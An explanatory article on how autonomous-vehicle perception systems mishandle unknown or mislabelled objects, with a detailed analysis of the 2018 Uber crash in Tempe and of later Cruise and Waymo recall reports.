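# How perception systems fail on objects outside their categories

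## What does it mean for an object to fall outside a system's categories?

A perception system is the part of a vehicle's software that turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a description of the surroundings. Most perception systems divide the road scene into separate objects and label each one from a fixed list of classes, such as car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. The system's class taxonomy is this list together with the behaviour that the rest of the software attaches to each class. An unknown object is one that belongs to none of the classes, such as a kangaroo when the taxonomy has no class for large animals. Many taxonomies also contain a residual class, a catch-all label such as "unknown" or "other".

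According to *2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025), the outline of a research workshop on road hazards that training labels leave out, most autonomous vehicles operate under a closed-world assumption. This is the assumption that whatever a vehicle encounters will resemble its training data.

The problem concerns automated driving systems (ADS) and driver-assistance systems. An ADS performs the whole driving task within set conditions. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry's standard vocabulary, uses the term for Levels 3 to 5 of its scale. A driver-assistance system steers or brakes while a human remains responsible for watching the road. SAE International calls the Level 1 and 2 versions "Driver Support Systems".

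Either kind has an operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developer intends it to work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported that Uber's test vehicles in Tempe, Arizona, could drive themselves only on routes the company had mapped, and that company rules excluded speeds above 45 mph and heavy rain or snow. These limits govern where and when a vehicle drives, but they don't determine which objects appear in its path, such as a mattress that falls off a truck on a dry, mapped, 40 mph road.

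### From sensor reading to driving decision

Engineers usually arrange the software as a chain of detection, classification, tracking, path prediction and planning. Detection locates an object and draws a box or outline around it, and classification labels it. One neural network often does both at once. It learns from boxed examples of the listed classes, so the choice of classes already influences what the vehicle detects. Other methods first group neighbouring lidar points into a cluster and label it later. On Uber's vehicle, one lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras supplied data for detection and classification.

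The later stages show how much depends on the label. Autoware, an open-source driving system, has public documentation that makes this easy to follow.

Tracking software joins detections from successive moments into a track, a record of one object's positions over time, and uses it to estimate the object's speed and path. In the Autoware Foundation's *multi_object_tracker*, the limits on matching new detections to existing tracks depend on the object's class. By default, the maximum footprint for an unknown object is fifty times that for a pedestrian. A default table also sorts the labels into three groups (unknown objects; cars and other large vehicles; motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians), and a detection can extend a track only if both are in the same group. If an object's label changes from "unknown" to "pedestrian", its new detections therefore cannot extend the old track, and the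 tracker has to estimate its speed afresh. The tracker has a motion model for unknown objects and estimates their velocity, but by default it does not pass that velocity on.

Path prediction estimates where each tracked object will go. The Autoware Foundation's *map_based_prediction* predicts that cars, buses and trucks will follow the road and that a person will continue in a straight line, except near a crosswalk, where it adds a path to the other side. Two objects with the same position and speed can therefore get different predicted paths because their labels differ. The Foundation's *autoware simpl prediction*, which uses a learned model, publishes paths only for labels on a list that the user sets. If the list contains only "vehicle" and "pedestrian", a cyclist gets no path. In 2018, one of Uber's test vehicles killed a pedestrian in Tempe. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation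 Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software predicted travel along the neighbouring lane when it labelled the pedestrian "vehicle" or "bicycle", and no movement when the label was "unknown".

Planning chooses the vehicle's path and speed. The Autoware Foundation's *autoware_motion_velocity_obstacle_stop_module* plans a stop only for object types listed in its settings, and it applies a separate sideways margin to unknown objects. The Autoware Foundation's *Avoidance module for static objects* describes another module, which steers round stopped objects only if the user has selected their class and keeps a distance that varies by class. The example settings for a car give a minimum distance of 0.2 metres, or 0.7 metres if the car is parked, because a door may open or someone may get out. Nobody can write a rule like this for an object with no category, because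 the rule depends on knowing what the object is.

These are settings in one open-source system, and users can change them. Companies that run commercial fleets seldom publish their settings. Some newer designs replace several stages with a single network, which makes the effect of any one label harder to trace.

### Why a classifier always returns a class

A closed-set classifier is a model that must assign every input to one of the classes it learned in training. The usual route from image to label appears in van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*. A network reduces the image to a set of numbers called features. A final layer combines the features into one raw score per class, and these raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1,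 which engineers read as probabilities. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the softmax value of class i is

p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

A classifier with three classes (car, cyclist and pedestrian) might produce the logits (4, 1, 0) for an image. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 58.3. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.936 for car, 0.047 for cyclist and 0.017 for pedestrian.

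Suppose another image produces the logits (−4, −7, −8). Each is 8 lower than before, so every exponential is smaller by a factor of e⁸, or about 2,981. This factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, and the probabilities are again 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The first image may match "car" well, while the second may match every class badly and "car" least badly, but softmax gives "car" the same probability for both because it uses only the differences between logits. Even if all three logits were equal, each class would get a probability of one third, and software that picks the largest value, with some rule for ties, would still return a label.

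The level that softmax discards can matter in practice. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) describes a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The top softmax value was 1.0 for an image from one of those classes and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, which belongs to none of them. A score computed from the raw logits separated the two images clearly, with 11.19 for the first and 7.11 for the second.

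The worked example lowered every logit by the same amount, but real unknown objects do not usually differ from known ones in this way. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) observed in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the average logit is often similar for known and unknown images. Unknown images tend to have a lower maximum logit and higher values elsewhere. Softmax partly preserves this flatter pattern, so the softmax value carries some information about unfamiliarity, but softmax also maps quite different sets of logits to similar probabilities.

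If each image is a point in feature space, a closed-set classifier divides the whole space among its known classes, including regions far from any training example. *Managing the unknown in machine learning*, a survey by Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2024), illustrates this with three known classes and two unknown ones. Every unknown sample falls in a region belonging to a known class, and samples of one unknown class fall where the probability of a known class is high. A high probability therefore indicates which side of the class boundaries a point lies on, but the point may still be far from all the training examples.

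Open-set recognition tries to fix this by requiring a model to classify inputs from known classes correctly and also flag inputs that belong to none of them. In the simplest version, the software returns "unknown" when a score falls below a threshold.

### Six failures that are easy to confuse

People who say a vehicle "did not recognise" something may mean any of six failures, which occur at different points in the chain and need different repairs.

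An object most clearly falls outside a system's categories when the system has no class for it. For example, kangaroos and wild boars appear in COOOL, a collection of more than 200 dashcam videos of common and rare road hazards described by AlShami and colleagues. If a system's taxonomy has no class for either animal, every named label is wrong. The problem is worse when the object resembles a known class. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fox shown to a classifier that has learned only dogs and cats. The classifier can easily mistake the fox for a dog because they share features, and it has no correct label to choose.

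An object from a known class can also look unusual. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a dog in a raincoat, and a similar case on the road is a pedestrian in a carnival costume. The correct label exists, but the network may not assign it. Statisticians call this covariate shift (the inputs change while the relation between input and correct label stays the same), and they call the arrival of new classes semantic shift. The line between the two is less firm than these definitions suggest, and *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) lists a costumed pedestrian standing beside the road under unknown objects. The distinction still matters to developers because they can handle costumes by collecting more pictures of pedestrians, while more pictures of boars help only if they also add a class to the taxonomy or give the classifier a way to reject inputs.

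Some objects combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way, such as a cyclist towing a canoe on a trailer. The software may label the bicycle correctly but misjudge the total length, or treat the canoe as a separate object following it. Known objects in unusual places or numbers pose a related difficulty. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) gives a tree in the middle of the street and a demonstration as examples. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, argue that such scenes are difficult only for a model that has learned to rely on location to identify objects.

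A known object may behave in a way that the taxonomy does not list for it, as when a pedestrian crosses in the middle of a block. The system can then label the object correctly and still predict the wrong path, because the fault lies in the behaviour attached to the class. The Tempe crash involved this failure too, and better recognition alone would not have corrected the prediction. The NTSB's report, quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

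Some hazards are surfaces or events rather than objects. Examples include black ice and smoke drifting across the road, the second of which appears in COOOL. Neither has a stable outline for a detector to box or a path for a tracker to follow. If the software draws a box around the smoke, the planner receives a report of a solid obstacle that does not exist; otherwise, it receives no information about the loss of visibility.

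The vehicle may also fail to detect an object at all. A child hidden behind a parked van produces no box, label or track, so better classification cannot help. Schmidt and colleagues treat this as a problem of missing information, which the system has to fill in from earlier observations or from general knowledge, such as the rule that one drives slowly past parked cars because children can appear. The system can also miss an object in plain view, because a detector that has learned only the listed classes may treat anything else as background.

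### Sensor faults and ordinary mistakes

A sensor fault, such as mud on a lens or low sun overexposing most of an image, degrades the input regardless of what is in front of the vehicle. Software can often check for faults directly. The automated driving system on Uber's vehicle could disengage and sound an alert to the operator after a sensor error or another fault, such as a problem with data recording. An unknown object, such as a kangaroo, may not trigger any of these checks, because the sensors may be working perfectly and producing a sharp image of it.

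Fog and unfamiliar cities change the appearance of the whole scene, but the objects in it are still cars and people. Researchers use the term out-of-distribution detection for methods that flag any departure from the training data, including a change of weather, whereas open-set recognition deals with new classes. An out-of-distribution detector that responds strongly to fog may therefore be poor at finding objects from new classes, such as boars.

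Ordinary misclassification is a mistake between known classes, as when the software labels a bus as a truck. The correct label was available, and a test on labelled pictures of buses and trucks will count the error. The same test doesn't measure how the software handles unknown objects, because it contains none. A classifier could label 99% of such pictures correctly and still label every kangaroo as a pedestrian. Van den Bergh and colleagues therefore measure accuracy on the known classes separately from the ability to reject unknown ones.

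Whether something counts as unknown depends on the system as much as on the thing itself. Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case, the industry's term for a rare and difficult situation, as an observation that has a probability close to zero given the training data. They conclude that adding suitable examples to the data removes the case. They use traffic jams as an example. One earlier scheme lists them as an anomaly, yet the Level 3 systems that BMW and Daimler sell operate only in traffic jams.

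## What went wrong in the 2018 Tempe crash?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 SUV controlled by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, but had no crosswalk at that point. The fullest account is the final report of the federal investigation, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software never braked for her.

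### The last six seconds

Uber's software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists. Its residual class was "other", the label for an unknown object. The NTSB reconstructed this timeline from the recorded data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
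| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Along the SUV's own lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Along the SUV's own lane, fully in its path |

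Herzberg was walking from the SUV's left to its right, but none of these predictions had her moving that way. At 1.5 seconds before impact, when she had partly entered the SUV's lane, the software planned to pass what it treated as a static object on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency. An alert sounded at 0.2 seconds. The operator began to steer at 0.02 seconds, and the SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The SUV had been slowing gently before the alert, but only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection.

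### Three rules about labels

The path predictor used an object's tracking history (its earlier positions) and a goal that depended on its label. For example, a vehicle in a travel lane would normally have the goal of continuing along that lane.

When an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and predicted its path as if it had just appeared. A single position gives no speed, so the software usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. This happened at 4.2 seconds, when the label changed from "other" to "vehicle", and again at 2.6 seconds, when it changed to "bicycle". Both times, the software predicted movement only after the object had kept its new label in a later observation.

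The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", because it had no basis for predicting where an unknown object was heading. It treated the object as stationary and counted it as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the SUV's path.

The software also assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a midblock crossing from the person's observed velocity, as long as it kept detecting the person and classifying them as a pedestrian. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so this crosswalk rule did not directly affect any of the predictions in the table.

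The first two rules, together with the lane-following goals for vehicles and bicycles, were enough to keep the software from recognizing the danger. Until Herzberg was in the SUV's lane, every path the software predicted for her stayed outside that lane.

Safety engineers singled out the loss of history as soon as the press described it. Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld noted that this loss ruled out any rule beginning "whatever we think it is, it is moving". Replying to Ladkin in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Driscoll (2019) doubted that a vehicle needs more than two classes for avoiding collisions: things it must not hit, and things light enough to hit safely, such as plastic bags.

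The reset does not explain everything. At 3.9 seconds, the software had used the label "vehicle" long enough to build some history, yet it still predicted that Herzberg would travel along the lane. Keeping the earlier track would have given it more evidence of sideways movement, but that would have helped only if observed motion could outweigh the goal attached to "vehicle". The NTSB does not describe how Uber's software balanced the two.

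### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g) or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second while it verified the hazard and calculated another path, or while the operator took control. Uber called this delay action suppression. According to the final report, the software gave no alert at the start of the delay, and the operator heard nothing until 0.2 seconds before the impact. IEEE Spectrum reported that the software did alert the operator at the start of the delay.

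Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the vehicle manoeuvre violently for no reason. This concern was reasonable because, as Ladkin observed, slamming on the brakes where a human driver would not is likely to cause rear-end collisions. Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind, although the count does not show that needless braking was the cause.

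If the hazard was still there after one second, the software calculated whether braking within the two limits could prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded the alert and began to slow the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to lessen an impact.

These rules worked badly together. By definition, an emergency required more braking than the limits allowed, and waiting another second at 43 mph could only increase the braking needed. The software could therefore brake hard after the delay only if the hazard had eased, perhaps because the object had moved away. If the hazard had not eased, avoiding a crash depended on the operator.

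### What earlier braking could have done

The recorded speeds make it possible to estimate how far the SUV was from the point of impact at each moment. Adding them up over time gives about 50 metres at 2.6 seconds and 22 metres at 1.2 seconds. (The same method gives 76 metres at 3.9 seconds, where the NTSB's figure is about 243 feet, or 74 metres.)

Under the 5 m/s³ jerk limit, deceleration takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to build up to the maximum of 7 m/s². For a vehicle that starts at v metres per second:

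speed lost during the build-up = ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s

distance covered during the build-up = 1.4v − (5 × 1.4³) / 6 = 1.4v − 2.3 metres

distance from there to a stop = (v − 4.9)² / (2 × 7) metres

At 2.6 seconds before the impact, the SUV was travelling at 44.6 mph (19.9 m/s). If it had started braking then, it would have stopped in about 42 metres, 26 while the braking built up and 16 after that. That would have left it about 8 metres short of Herzberg without exceeding Uber's limit on deceleration or on how quickly deceleration could change. The situation would not have met Uber's definition of an emergency, so the one-second delay would not have applied. The SUV could have begun such a stop as late as about 2.2 seconds before the impact.

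At 1.2 seconds before impact, the SUV was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and was 22 metres from Herzberg. Stopping within the software's limits on deceleration and jerk would have taken about 40 metres. Even if the software had started braking at once, the SUV would have reached her before its deceleration built up to 7 m/s², and it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. Without the jerk limit, it could have braked at the full 7 m/s² immediately, and the impact speed would have been about 18 mph.

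Tempe police determined that the SUV could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road, which is more than either figure. Braking at that rate from 43.2 mph, it would have stopped in just under 21 metres. This is slightly less than the distance available, though a delay of a tenth of a second would have used up the margin. With 1.2 seconds left, Uber's limits made the collision unavoidable, and even braking as hard as the SUV physically could might have narrowly failed to prevent it.

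The software could have known enough to start braking 2.6 seconds before impact if it had kept Herzberg's positions in one track, whatever her label, and extended her motion in a straight line. According to the NTSB, she was about 10 feet from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact and had just entered the left through lane at 3.9 seconds. The road was 51 feet wide, so subtracting two 13.6-foot lanes and a 4-foot bicycle lane puts the near edge of the left through lane about 20 feet from the kerb. She had therefore walked about 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, nearly 6 feet per second. At that pace she would enter the SUV's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the software recorded an object partly in the SUV's path. A straight-line forecast made at 3.9 seconds would therefore have predicted a collision, and by 2.6 seconds before impact, lidar had been detecting her for 2.6 seconds.

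This estimate assumes that the lidar detections were steady enough to join into one track, that Herzberg kept a constant pace, and that the planner would have braked for a predicted collision with an unnamed object. It ignores any delay in the computer or the brakes, although it leaves about 0.4 seconds to spare. It also does not show how often the same rule would have stopped the vehicle for harmless objects elsewhere on its routes.

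A vehicle can also avoid a pedestrian without stopping, by slowing enough for the person to get out of the way. Volvo's own emergency braking was off during the trip because its radars used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brake module could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated how its system would have performed, assuming ideal sensors and 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. In the simulations, braking began 1.4 seconds before the impact. It prevented the collision in 17 cases, because the slower SUV arrived after she had moved past, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a motorised dummy, and a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Volvo's system detects pedestrians as a class, so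 these results are stronger evidence for late, hard braking than for tracking objects without classifying them.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash. It resumed them in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could treat a pedestrian as intending to cross midblock. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking to lessen an impact and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact under the new jerk limit would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph, if the 7 m/s² deceleration limit stayed in place. Volvo's emergency braking now also stayed on, after Uber moved its own radars to another frequency.

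Uber reported that false alarms had not increased, but it had gathered the evidence at 25 mph or less, and the Tempe vehicles drove at up to 45 mph.

Uber also replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. In this simulation, the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the SUV's path. It began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. This result is believable because 88 metres is about twice the distance the SUV needed under the old limits.

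The simulation is weaker evidence about which fix mattered. Uber ran it on a crash its engineers had already studied, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier factual report from the same investigation, mentions that the software included other changes too. The new version also labelled Herzberg correctly, so the test does not show whether retaining an object's history would by itself have saved someone the software kept mislabelling.

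### The operator and the probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone, which was streaming a television show, had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. Four nights later, under the same lighting, a police officer driving the SUV slowly towards the site could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

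This finding belongs first because the vehicle was a prototype, its developer expected it to make mistakes, and the operator was there to catch them. But Uber had made her task harder. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed the video from the cameras that faced its operators. The contributing factors named by the NTSB included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight, and its lack of protection against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a system that seldom fails. The NTSB also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes the Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, describing the actions of both the system and the operator as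 symptoms of an "ineffective safety culture".

Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for the crash, according to *What's my role?* (2024), an analysis of responsibility for AI-based systems. The company settled with Herzberg's family out of court. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

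Marquette Law School's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunctions May Not Be So Complicated After All* (2020) puts more blame on the engineers. It argues that the NTSB traced the software's behaviour to negligent programming decisions that anyone can understand, rather than to an algorithm that nobody can explain. The timeline supports this for the prediction and braking rules, which people wrote. The unstable labels are harder to trace to a single decision. These software faults matter more than the operator's conduct for vehicles that have no one on board to compensate for them.

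### Could the software recognise jaywalkers?

Two weeks before the NTSB met to decide the cause, news organisations reported a simpler explanation. Beene and Levin wrote in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018 Wasn't Programmed to Spot Jaywalkers* (2019) that Uber had not programmed the car to "recognize and react to jaywalkers". IEEE Spectrum went further, reporting that the system could classify someone as a pedestrian only if they were near a crosswalk.

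The *Vehicle Automation Report* says the system did not label Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the final report repeats this almost word for word. Yet both documents also say that when pedestrians were away from crosswalks, the software predicted their paths from their observed velocities for as long as it continued to label them as pedestrians. It could not have done this if the label had required a crosswalk. In its analysis, the final report adds that the system could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking, and it attributes the failure to classify Herzberg to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

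Most likely, the software could label a jaywalker as a pedestrian but did not predict that one would cross. The press was right that the software assigned jaywalkers no goal, but probably wrong that it could not recognize them as pedestrians. Neither NTSB document gives a technical reason why the classifier never settled on "pedestrian". A person walking beside a bicycle may have resembled parts of two classes.

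### Was anything outside the categories?

Uber's list of classes included "pedestrian", so adding classes for rare objects would not have helped Herzberg. In that respect, the crash was an ordinary misclassification. A classifier that labelled her correctly and consistently might have prevented it even under Uber's old rules, because the software could then have predicted her path from her velocity. The crash also provides no evidence about how often vehicles meet objects that fit none of their classes.

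A class taxonomy also includes the behaviour attached to each class, and Uber's had no goal that matched a person crossing midblock. The software also repeatedly labelled Herzberg "other", the class it reserved for unknown objects. It would have treated a loose horse or a rolling tyre with that label the same way, assuming that the object was stationary and disregarding it until it was in the SUV's path. The crash is therefore good evidence about how one system treated objects it could not name, even though Herzberg belonged to a class that it could name.

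Labels also change from moment to moment in systems other than Uber's. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) examined 1,118 hours of driving data that Lyft collected in Palo Alto. The most likely class changed during observation for 2.1% of the tracked objects. Most of these changes were between "unknown" and a named class, but about 14,500 objects switched from one named class to another. Smoothing the labels with a majority vote over half a second corrected only 1 to 3% of the cases, so most of the switches were not momentary. A rule like Uber's would have discarded the history of about one in fifty objects at least once.

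Ivanovic and colleagues built a forecasting model that avoids the reset. It keeps each object's past positions, speeds and accelerations, and uses the classifier's probabilities for all classes instead of a single label. The same motion equations apply to every object and allow movement in any direction, because the object's class may not be known in advance. Good probabilities are still hard to obtain. In the Lyft data, the classifier gave its top class a probability of more than 90% on average, and it was overconfident even for objects whose labels switched.

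## What other category gaps have crash reports and recalls revealed?

Herzberg belonged to a class on Uber's list, so the Tempe crash does not show how vehicles handle things and situations their designers did not plan for. Recall reports include such cases. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles or driving software must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Robotaxi companies own their cars and usually fix defects by updating the software, so a recall need not take a car off the road. Many of their reports describe defects they had already fixed.

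The reports are short. In all seven filings examined below, the robotaxi companies Cruise and Waymo left the standard form's space for the cause of the defect empty or marked it "NR" (not reported). Their descriptions of the defects often indicate whether the software failed to detect something, classify it, predict its path or respond to it. But the companies rarely mention the classes in their software, so an outsider can seldom tell whether a class was missing or was linked to the wrong behaviour.

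### Familiar vehicles in unfamiliar combinations

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead of it. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one, and then the bus slowed. The software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, so the car began to brake too late.

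This was a failure of prediction in which the software, as in Tempe, gave more weight to an assumption about the object than to evidence of how it was moving. Cruise did not report whether its taxonomy had a class for articulated vehicles, but the software evidently treated the two sections as linked, because it used the movement of one to predict the movement of the other. A new class would therefore probably not have prevented the crash. A simpler rule might have, such as keeping a safe distance from the nearest surface ahead and braking when it slows.

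Cruise introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January 2023. It installed an update two days after the crash and said the problem would not recur, but it did not describe what the update changed.

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was driving straight along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that part of the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A driverless Waymo car approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds and injured nobody.

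Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) also attributes the defect to prediction. The software could mispredict the motion of a towed vehicle if the wheels on its rearmost axle were turned and it stayed at an angle. When a truck tows a pickup backwards, the pickup's steering wheels are at the rear, and if they are turned, they can hold it out to one side for the whole journey. Software would get this wrong if it assumed that a towed vehicle swings into line, or that a pickup travels in the direction it faces. Waymo did not disclose the path its software predicted or the label it gave the pickup.

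Two Waymo cars hit the same pickup within minutes, although the company plausibly called such an encounter "exceptionally rare". Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same object, whereas human drivers vary. An object's rarity therefore gives less protection when it stays on the road in an area with many of the company's cars. Waymo did not report how many of its cars passed the pickup safely, so the filing gives no failure rate per encounter.

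### Thin or neglected obstacles

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole, a common object that is easy to see. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions for such a collision. The pole had to stand within the road's boundaries, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the drivable surface. The perception system had to give it a low "damage score". The pole also had to be in the car's intended path, with no other objects nearby that the car would avoid.

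Waymo does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. If so, the car detected the pole, but the software treated it as fairly safe to hit. That would be a category failure in a broad sense, even if the software had no "pole" class. The two-class scheme that Driscoll suggested after the Tempe crash (must not hit, or safe to hit) could fail in the same way. Such a system would not need to identify the pole as a pole, but if it classed the pole as safe to hit, the car would have no reason to stop.

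The other conditions imply that a mapped road edge or a nearby object would normally have kept the car away from a pole that the software had scored wrongly. Waymo changed how the software responds to poles and added hard edges beside them on the map. The map changes protect cars only from permanent objects that Waymo has surveyed, so they would not help with a ladder left in the same alley.

Waymo's cars hit chains and gates much more often. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and soon asked the company about seven such collisions since December 2022. Waymo later reported nine more, the last on 11 December 2024, for a total of 16. None caused an injury. Chains and gates are common at the entrances to car parks and private roads, so a gap in a system's abilities can involve ordinary objects.

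Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the 16 collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected or how the Waymo ADS responded". The company does not specify which explanation applies to which collisions, though the two problems call for different repairs. A chain across a driveway is thin, reflects little laser light back to a lidar unit and has open space above and below it, so a detector could easily miss it or discard the few lidar points as noise. A gate is much larger, but it may stand where the map shows a drivable lane, and the software has to work out whether it is open, closed or moving. Better detection would help with the chain, while the gate may need a class with its own behaviour or a rule against driving into any solid object.

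Waymo had identified these barriers as a weakness before the investigation began. It said a software release of 7 November 2024 "significantly reduced the likelihood" of hitting them, a more modest claim than Cruise made about its bus fix. The last of the 16 collisions happened while Waymo was still installing the release across its fleet, and the company did not say which version that car was running.

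### Flooded roads

Surfaces fit badly into software built around separate objects, but a flood in April 2026 exposed a weakness in how a car responded to water it had detected. An empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and kept going. The company described the defect as a tendency to slow for such water on higher-speed roads without stopping.

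The software detected the water and had some way of representing dangerous water, so the failure was in the response. Choosing a response is hard partly because detecting water does not reveal its depth. Stopping for every large puddle would often block traffic needlessly, but a car that drives through deep water can lose control. Waymo did not explain how its software balanced these risks, or why the defect affected only faster roads.

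As its first remedy, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain on the day of the incident but did not change the driving software. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. In May, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and told Waymo to file an amended report describing it. This restriction works as long as forecasts and maps identify the danger in advance, but a burst water main can flood a road on a dry day.

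### Freeway construction zones

A construction zone may contain only familiar objects, such as cones, signs, trucks and people. Their arrangement closes the lane, and a system could label every cone correctly without working out that it should stay on one side of them.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 entries into freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs marking a ramp as closed, which Waymo says the cars "did not recognize". On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributed the Bay Area entries to the software wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

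The Phoenix entries were therefore failures of recognition, though it is unclear whether the cars missed the signs or detected them without connecting them to a closure. The phrase "and/or" makes it unclear whether the Bay Area entries were also failures of recognition. A better way of interpreting the scene would help a car that fails to recognise a closed lane, but not one that recognises the closure and ranks another hazard as worse.

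Waymo suspended freeway driving and filed the recall on 17 June. Its new software addressed both explanations by recognising construction zones better and giving them higher priority relative to other hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, a useful precaution because it does not depend on a firm classification. Waymo also arranged more remote help from staff for cars in these zones. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

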